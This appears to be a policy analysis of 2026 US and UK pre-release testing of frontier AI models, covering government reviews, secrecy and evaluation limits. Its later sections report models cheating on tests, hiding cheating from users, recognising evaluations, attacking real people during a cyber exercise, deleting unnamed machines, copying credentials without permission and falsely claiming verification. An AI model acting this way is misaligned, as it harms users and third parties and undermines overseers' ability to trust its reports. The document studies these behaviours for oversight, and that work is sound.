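The one other notable difference BGR found from the draft is that the signed order added the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, to the officials the three agencies must consult. The order does not name CAISI. Some officials thought it gave a new group of agencies work CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

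The order also specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for new models. This clause prevents officials from treating the order as a licensing law, but it does not limit their powers under other laws.

The government used one of those powers within two weeks. The Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the decision but suspended both models for all its customers. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic and said it might preview how the administration would regulate AI in practice.

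Even without such measures, a company might hesitate to decline a voluntary review. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a memo by the law firm Skadden, point out that the order doesn't penalize companies that decline. But they warn that these companies may be at a disadvantage when they compete for government contracts or want to become trusted partners themselves.

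### Was GPT-5.6 "cleared"?

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was nearly ready when Trump signed the order, but the review process did not yet exist. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month before its first release, and chief executive Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. OpenAI thought it might have to release the model in stages but did not expect the government to approve customers one by one.

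According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Altman spoke on 24 June to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Techopedia describes the call as a reported warning not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without prior approval. By the next day it was known that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

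OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company sent the government the names of possible customers and received feedback on them. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI described the limit as a government request and a short-term step. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

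CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that the public launch would be on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

None of these accounts attributes the delay to a fault in GPT-5.6. The source who spoke to Axios said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI also pointed out that the order's review process was not ready. On launch day, Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether the extra 13 days made the model safer.

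More is known about Fable 5, which returned on 1 July. Techopedia reports that Anthropic had retrained a filter to block the technique that had worried the government, and that CAISI checked that the filter worked in more than 99% of attempts. Anthropic maintained that the technique was routine security research and that researchers could reproduce it on other companies' models. Officials may therefore have overreacted, but in this case the problem was at least stated and the fix was tested.

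Many news reports said that the government had "cleared" GPT-5.6. One of them, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026), cited Axios, whose story relied on one unnamed source who spoke of a "green light". OpenAI also said that government leadership had given it a green light. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were up to the companies.

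The official was right about the law, since OpenAI needed no licence and the order expressly avoids creating one. But OpenAI could hardly treat the government's request for a delay as optional. Officials had also vetted the first customers, and that same month the Commerce Department had forced a competitor to withdraw its two best models. "Cleared" suggests a formal decision under published rules, and there were none. It is more accurate to say that OpenAI delayed the launch at the government's request and went ahead once officials no longer objected.

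Critics worried more about the absence of rules than about the delay. According to Roytburg and Nolan, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or transparency. A company that loses out under such a system has no published criteria to cite and no way to appeal. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that he would welcome clear regulation, but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Altman was more positive in July, saying that government testing was good if the process was understandable, fair and quick.

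### The unpublished framework

The review process was supposed to provide those rules. On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

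Most of what is publicly known comes from people who were briefed on that meeting and spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the most detail. A covered model must be closed, meaning the developer does not let others download it. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several offices carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions.

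During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes these to be the developer's own employees. If so, the framework covers a company's internal use of a model before release, which the 2023 promises left out. But the limit is voluntary and would last at most 30 days, only a small part of the time a company may use a model internally.

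The administration has not fully explained in public why it is keeping the framework private. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and the White House official told Axios that the government would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer who knew the exact questions and threshold could train a model to score just below it, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government most. Neither danger applies to the list of participating offices, the timetable, or what happens when officials and a developer disagree.

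Supporters of stricter AI rules and supporters of lighter ones both objected to the White House keeping its model evaluation framework secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" in a post quoted in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was mainly concerned that a secret process could become more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

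Smaller developers had commercial objections as well. Few companies took part in the discussions, and the rest did not know the terms. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some of them feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. Nolan also gives the opposite view, that leaving open models out could help smaller companies catch up because they would face fewer obstacles. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether customers come to treat the review as a sign of quality.

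More than a month after the meeting, on 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

### Which later models went through review?

There is no public register of reviewed models, so the evidence is limited to what companies and officials choose to mention. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, referred to a US review. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the review was voluntary and did not amount to preclearance. Anthropic initially released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, and said it was working with the government to extend access to others.

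These are all flagship models or models built for cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico in September that the administration's policy was to review "every new frontier model" before release, which suggests there were other reviews. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't work out which of the autumn's other releases met it. GPT-6.2 is an obvious candidate because OpenAI rated it at its Critical level for cybersecurity, but the company's level and the NSA's threshold are separate measures. Smaller updates such as GPT-6.1 Terra are even harder to guess.

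### Britain's access in the autumn of 2026

UK AISI was in a strong position at the start of September. In late 2025 the UK government (2025) described UK AISI's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body. OpenAI had let UK AISI test GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6 Astra before release.

Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. A likely reason is that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also helped to delay GPT-5.6, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security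 Institute tests*).

The senior official who spoke to Politico said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before its partners received the models, and that the developers were American companies. The official also described this as existing policy. UK AISI had tested both GPT-5.6 and Astra before their release, so that description fits the earlier record only if the policy was about which government got access first.

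The American position makes some sense, because a model that can find unknown security flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them. But if the British testers go second, they can easily end up not testing at all. If the American review takes most of the time before launch, a company must either delay the launch for them or leave them out. Even before this request, UK AISI sometimes had only a few days with a model.

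On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, so that American developers could again share models with Britain before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, repeats the Telegraph's report without confirmation from the president's representatives or the two companies. The change does not oblige the companies to cooperate.

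Levi and colleagues had written in the summer that the British government had a more institutionalised role in testing than the American framework provided. That is true of the institute's staff and experience, but its access depends on mostly American companies, and a request from one White House office interrupted that access for a few weeks.

### Meta, Amazon and the Chinese developers

CAISI's May 2026 announcement does not mention Meta or Amazon. Their absence does not break a promise, since neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments required government access before release. Meta later attended the August meeting, and Nolan writes that the companies there agreed to the proposed arrangement. That arrangement would not cover any model that Meta releases for download, as Meta did with Llama 4.

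Amazon's position is less clear. Fortune's two accounts of the August meeting do not name it as a participant, though both say other companies attended. Amazon may have given CAISI models without announcing it, but neither the announcement nor the reports of the meeting provide evidence of that.

CAISI tests Chinese models too, but only after release. It published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. It did not need the company's cooperation, because anyone can download these models. Such tests can warn businesses about security flaws, but they come too late for the developer to fix them before release.

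The framework therefore leaves out the open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which worry American officials because they are not far behind the best American ones. The government could hardly have included them, since a Chinese company has little reason to give American intelligence officials an unreleased model. But it could have included American open models, for which testing before release arguably matters more than for closed ones, because a developer can't recall an open model or stop users from removing its safeguards.

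The administration has a competitive reason to be lenient. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, David Sacks, the White House's former senior adviser on AI, warned that other countries would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down" (The Next Web, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). His warning was about the controls on closed models, but the argument applies even more strongly to American developers of open models, who compete most directly with the Chinese companies.

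### More tests, fewer published results

In early June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo, the instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models and share its findings within the government.

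Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish again where possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he supported the NSA's involvement but argued that open findings help other researchers and show how Chinese models compare with American ones. He cited two published evaluations, both of DeepSeek's models. A pause in CAISI's reports makes readers even more dependent on what developers choose to put in their system cards for information about American models.

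CAISI had still not resumed publication by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two directors had left. The first lasted only days in April. The second, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

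Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about the claim. Critics fear that political considerations could now influence what the centre finds or discloses. Others think that closer contact with the president could bring it more attention and money. Its budget is small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Even if the claim is true, it does not show that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders would have no way to notice while CAISI publishes nothing.

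The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where government researchers crash new vehicles and publish the results. Unlike crash-test results, a detailed cyber evaluation might help an attacker. But CAISI could publish the names of the models it tested, the kinds of risk it looked at and its general conclusions without revealing dangerous details, as it and its British partner did in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people should not have to accept AI on "institutional faith" when they could have verifiable evidence.

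The range of risks covered has also narrowed, at least on paper. The red-teaming that companies promised the White House in 2023 covered risks from weapons to bias. The 2026 order ties its review to cyberattack ability alone, so a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks in general, and it may well test for biological dangers under them, but its silence makes that impossible to confirm.

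UK AISI still tests models for a wider range of issues. Its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI included in the system card, covered alignment and monitoring, neither of which the American order mentions. It also still publishes findings, and in the summer of 2026 it described what Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did during its cyber tests. Because CAISI is not publishing findings, UK AISI has become the main government source of public findings about American models. The White House's September request would have cut off its early access to those models.

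## Do these practices still work on more capable models?

Outside testing still leads developers to fix faults, some serious, but it has become less useful for showing that a model is safe. The strongest models break the rules of the tests and often suspect that they are being tested. Some have affected real people and systems before developers published system cards for them.

### Faults that testers found and developers fixed

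On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what government testers had found in their products. The clearest case in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) concerns ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and acts on them for a user. CAISI found two security flaws that could, in certain circumstances, have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. At first CAISI thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a trick that misled the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

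Early access to the agent helped CAISI understand its design, but CAISI red-teamed the version already on sale. The case is therefore better evidence for long-term cooperation than for a single test before launch.

UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. It sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response OpenAI changed the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. OpenAI said that by the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that an ordinary user trying the same thing would probably have lost their account.

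Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers also attacked several versions of the filters around Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found. After the testers found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured the whole system of filters, because a patch would have stopped only that technique.

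The companies wrote these accounts themselves and could choose which cases to include. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that CAISI's work had led to security improvements, but added no details. Still, both companies admitted serious weaknesses and explained what they had changed, which makes their accounts more convincing than a general statement that testing is valuable.

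The GPT-5.6 card has later examples. Before launch, OpenAI fixed everything its four private red-teaming companies had reported. Its own automated search also found a jailbreak that let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite all the safeguards, and further changes reduced the figure to 0% for that one jailbreak. OpenAI also worked to block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

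It is hard to tell whether such fixes are making models steadily harder to jailbreak. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reported that finding a universal jailbreak took minutes for one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute still often needed only hours to get past GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards. The two results aren't directly comparable, partly because OpenAI let the testers see how its filters responded.

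### How capable is GPT-5.6 Sol?

Capability tests have a different problem. METR's main measure of capability is the *50% time horizon*. METR collects software tasks, estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and works out the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

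The measure assumes that the model is trying to do the task as intended, but GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model that METR had tested with its standard software. The estimate of the model's ability therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

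| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven working weeks, and 11,400 hours would be more than five years of full-time work. In 2025, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

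None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating attempts as failures may understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

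The spread from 11 to 270 hours means that this test could no longer determine the model's true ability, which may lie outside that range. METR's verdict on automated AI research relied partly on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend, which made a sudden leap unlikely. That was reasonable, but an evaluator who relies on the trend will struggle to notice a model that departs from it, and finding such models is one of the main reasons for testing.

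Cheating does not necessarily get worse with every release. In UK AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. METR says the wording of the instructions can affect the rate, and UK AISI treats its counts as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some cases. In one case, UK AISI had accidentally set up an exercise that was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems, which set off a security alert.

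### When a model suspects a test

Tests are a weaker guide to how a model will behave in use if the model can tell testing from use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and it may behave the same way even if it does, but a tester can't assume this. Suppose a model shows no misbehaviour in 500 test runs. If all the runs resembled normal use, the tester could be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour was below about 0.6%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only 20 would be unaffected, and no misbehaviour in 20 runs rules out only rates above about 14% at the same confidence level. Even those 20 may be affected, because a model can recognise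 a test without writing that down.

During its audits, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for such unwritten suspicion. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little or no indication of how, or how much, the model's choices changed. Without that information, readers know that the audit results are less reliable, but not whether they look too good or too bad.

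Other models have lower rates. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. In one of Apollo's tests, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. UK AISI measured rates of 3.2% and 9% in two tests of the same model. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show a steady rise across the industry. Apollo warned that a lower rate could mean the model had become less aware of tests, or only that its awareness had become harder to see.

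Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 UK AISI discovered that Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a cyber exercise. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm.

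*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation to check the defence that the model thought everyone involved was simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

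This makes bad results more informative than good ones. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). METR had anticipated this problem in its report on GPT-5.6. It found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because the misbehaviour suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR wrote that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model could be either better behaved or better at avoiding detection. METR thinks that finding out which is true takes deep access to the developer's internal systems, so an ordinary test before release isn't enough.

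The written reasoning that evaluators use to investigate such questions is also becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for UK AISI, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected, and that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

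### Harm before release

Testing a model before release protects the public only if the danger starts with the release. Several incidents in 2026 happened before release, while developers or their partners were testing a model or using it internally.

Anthropic found three incidents in its review of cyber evaluation runs. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the company discovered a fourth in a set of transcripts that its search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to a real third party's systems. When Anthropic released the model in February, neither the company nor readers of the system card knew about the incident.

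Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An automated scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no further cases as serious as the four. The result is fairly reassuring, though it depends on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by other versions of Claude.

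A mistaken internet connection caused the fourth incident, as it had the first three. Better isolation would have prevented all four, and UK AISI has since strengthened its isolation and stopped giving models internet access by default in cyber tests. But testing itself adds to the risk, because evaluators remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do, and a mistake in the set-up then has worse consequences than it would with the public version. As models become better at attacking computers, evaluators need stronger isolation to run the same kind of test safely.

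Models also pose risks when they do ordinary work inside a company. OpenAI's monitors caught one case in which GPT-5.6 Sol could not find three virtual machines it had permission to delete, so it cleaned up three others that the user had not named. The user may have lost work. On another occasion, the model restarted a stalled job by copying login credentials between machines, which it did not have permission to do. It also changed a research draft to state that it had verified an equation, knowing that it had not.

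OpenAI rates such behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI describes the rates as low and had seen no level 4 actions. OpenAI's staff had the model before customers did, so they encountered these faults first.

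The White House commitments cover only public releases. A developer could therefore keep all three practices and still publish nothing about months of internal use, or about a model it never releases, such as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

### A card for a changing product

A system card starts to go out of date after release, because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI writes in the GPT-5.6 card that it keeps changing its models, and that the scores it gives for older ones come from recent versions and may differ slightly from those in the original cards.

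Safeguards can change faster than models. OpenAI plans to keep fixing jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 as people report them, so a month after launch the protection could be better than the system card indicates, or worse if attackers find new methods faster than OpenAI blocks them. OpenAI also lets security workers and biology organisations it has vetted use the model with fewer restrictions, but the same card covers both them and the general public.

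OpenAI updated the card on 3 August, 25 days after the public launch, to add results from a new automated attacker. This helps readers who return to it, but customers who chose the model on launch day relied on the earlier evidence.

### Monitoring, internal reports and tests from real use

Developers and evaluators have three main responses to these limits. The simplest is to keep testing and monitoring the model after launch. OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded from their work with the government institutes in 2025 that long cooperation finds more than a single evaluation. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI promised to run automated attacks on its own safeguards continuously and to have more outside testing done.

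Monitoring in use also catches things that no tester thought of, but it misses some. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology material and 80.6% of the high-risk cyber material. Monitoring an agent is harder because its actions may look innocent. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors that saw only the model's actions were much less reliable than those that could read its reasoning. The model sometimes described a strategy as cheating in its reasoning, then played it down or left it out when it reported to the user. Continuous monitoring therefore depends heavily on visible reasoning, which may be less available in later models.

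A second reply is to report on internal use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers how the company reviews a model before its own staff use it, how it monitors that use, and how it treats unreleased models. For some kinds of misalignment, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm through outside use unlikely compared with harm through internal use. If that is right, a card written for a public launch mainly covers the less dangerous setting. Test recognition remains a problem, though, and the report lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

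The most promising response to models recognising tests is to build the tests from real usage. OpenAI had already used past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden content, and it used the same method to look for misaligned behaviour. It found that the model almost never reasoned about grading or monitoring in these simulations, but did so significantly more in some artificial tests.

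The method is harder to apply to agents, because their actions change files and other systems. OpenAI had a second model simulate those systems' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of earlier work. To check the realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of real and simulated records and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect imitation.

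The results also show that testing a model in only one setting can give the wrong impression of how it behaves in another. OpenAI forecast that Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT conversations, but Sol took more level 3 actions in coding work inside the company.

Tests based on real usage also have weaknesses. The simulation's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, a larger error than for forbidden content. A tester needs about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a million. Past conversations also can't include uses that only a stronger model makes possible. And because the developer holds the data, an outside evaluator can't repeat the test without access to customers' conversations, so these more realistic tests may be less independent.

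### What carries over to the next model

Much of what developers and evaluators have built since 2022 still works for stronger models. CAISI's specialists, for example, could use their existing knowledge of computer security to test an agent. Contract terms also carry over. OpenAI had the same right to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol as it had for GPT-5. Disclosure habits carry over too, such as giving outside evaluators a section in the system card and linking to their full reports.

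The weaknesses of these practices also carry over to more capable models. METR says OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any of its conclusions about GPT-5.6. But it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI's power to block conclusions matters more with a stronger model, because METR has to rely more on what OpenAI tells it.

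Tests become less useful as models improve. OpenAI replaced its old hacking challenges with 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the new set. OpenAI also replaced two tests of AI self-improvement, one because models were close to the maximum score and the other because some of its questions were impossible to answer under the test conditions. In biology, the new models passed three of the four tests that OpenAI uses for its High level, but on two of those three they all scored below GPT-5.5. OpenAI thinks this may be noise in tests that have become too easy.

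A test that every new model passes can still justify caution, and OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology partly for that reason. But developers now need harder tests to show that a model is below a capability threshold. OpenAI has three for its Critical level in biology, and GPT-5.6 passed none of them. One asks the model to predict how well altered viruses will package genetic material. Sol scored 0.529 on it, almost exactly the same as GPT-5.5 and below the test's threshold of 0.600.

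Harder tests take more work to build. To measure a time horizon of 270 hours properly, METR would need tasks of about that length and an estimate of how long people take to finish them. If one expert completed each of 20 such tasks once, that would take 5,400 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. No evaluator could do this in a testing window of a few weeks, so most of it would have to happen between releases.

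Failures can provide some of the new test material. Järviniemi and colleagues turned UK AISI's own security incident into a simulation that evaluators can run on other models, including ones from companies not involved in the original test.

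## Does competition explain what was kept and what was thinned?

Competition explains much of the record, especially why developers gave up promises to pause and why outside testers get so little time. It doesn't explain as well why companies in the same market behaved so differently, or why OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or withheld some of their strongest models in 2026.

### Why a company might skip a test it wants everyone to run

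Testing takes time, and a system card gives away information about what a model can do and where its safeguards failed. Rivals can win customers during the delay and learn from the card. Some of the benefits of testing, such as fewer accidents and more public trust in AI, also go to companies that did no testing. Developers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each one limits its testing and disclosure even though they would all prefer that everyone did more.

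Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, are about to release similar models. A full outside test with a frank report costs the company that does it $40 million. It also saves both companies $30 million each by making accidents, lawsuits and a public backlash less likely. If only one company tests, the other launches first and takes $20 million of business from it. The table shows gains and losses in millions of dollars, compared with neither company testing.

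| | Birch tests | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alder tests | Alder +20, Birch +20 | Alder −30, Birch +50 |
| Alder skips | Alder +50, Birch −30 | Alder 0, Birch 0 |

If both test, each saves 30 from its own test and 30 from the other's, and pays 40, for a net gain of 20. But Alder does better by skipping its test, whether or not Birch tests. If Birch tests, Alder gets 50 by skipping instead of 20, and if Birch skips, Alder gets 0 instead of −30. The same is true for Birch, so both skip and get 0, although both would rather have 20.

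Skipping is worth an extra $30 million whether or not the other company tests, so any expected penalty above that makes testing more profitable. The penalty could be a $140 million fine with a one-in-four chance of being caught, which averages $35 million, or a loss of reputation that drives away $35 million worth of customers and recruits. If Birch tests, Alder then makes $15 million by skipping and $20 million by testing. If Birch skips, Alder loses $35 million by skipping and $30 million by testing. Both companies now test. If the penalty is loss of reputation and only Alder has a reputation to lose, Alder tests and Birch still skips.

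A penalty for skipping the test doesn't ensure that companies test well, though. Suppose a company can run a hurried test that costs $10 million, barely delays the launch, saves each company only $5 million and looks the same from outside as a full one. If its rival tests fully, the company gets $45 million (30 + 5 − 10 + 20) by running the hurried test, instead of $20 million with a full one. If its rival also runs a hurried test, it gets $0 instead of −$25 million. Both companies therefore choose the hurried test. Each can truthfully say that outsiders tested its model, but both end up with the same payoff as if there were no testing and no penalty.

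Repeated releases can give companies a reason to keep testing. If Alder and Birch each agree to test for as long as the other does, a company that breaks the agreement gains $30 million once and then loses $20 million on every later release. Breaking it doesn't pay if the company values each release at least 60% as much as the one before. The agreement works only if each company can see whether the other tested, which is one reason system cards matter to rivals. It also fails if a company believes that the next model or two will decide the race.

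The payoffs in the example are made up, but they give a rough idea of what to look for. If competition explains the changes, companies would keep the practices that outsiders can see, cut the parts they can't, and give up the most expensive promises first.

### What the companies said about their rivals

Many people who build the models accept the argument about competition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, says each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by someone who missed the chance to sign the statement, adds that the two leading companies need to pay off debts and justify their valuations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also warned that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom.

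In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, to let it lower its requirements if a competing developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous, and that its own safeguards could then do less to reduce the danger. To lower its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

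The reasoning is sound for some dangers. If anyone can already get help with an attack from one chatbot, a refusal by a second one prevents little. The reasoning is weaker for accidents that OpenAI's own agents might cause, because each additional unsafe agent adds to the harm. The conditions limit how far the requirements can fall, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met most of the conditions.

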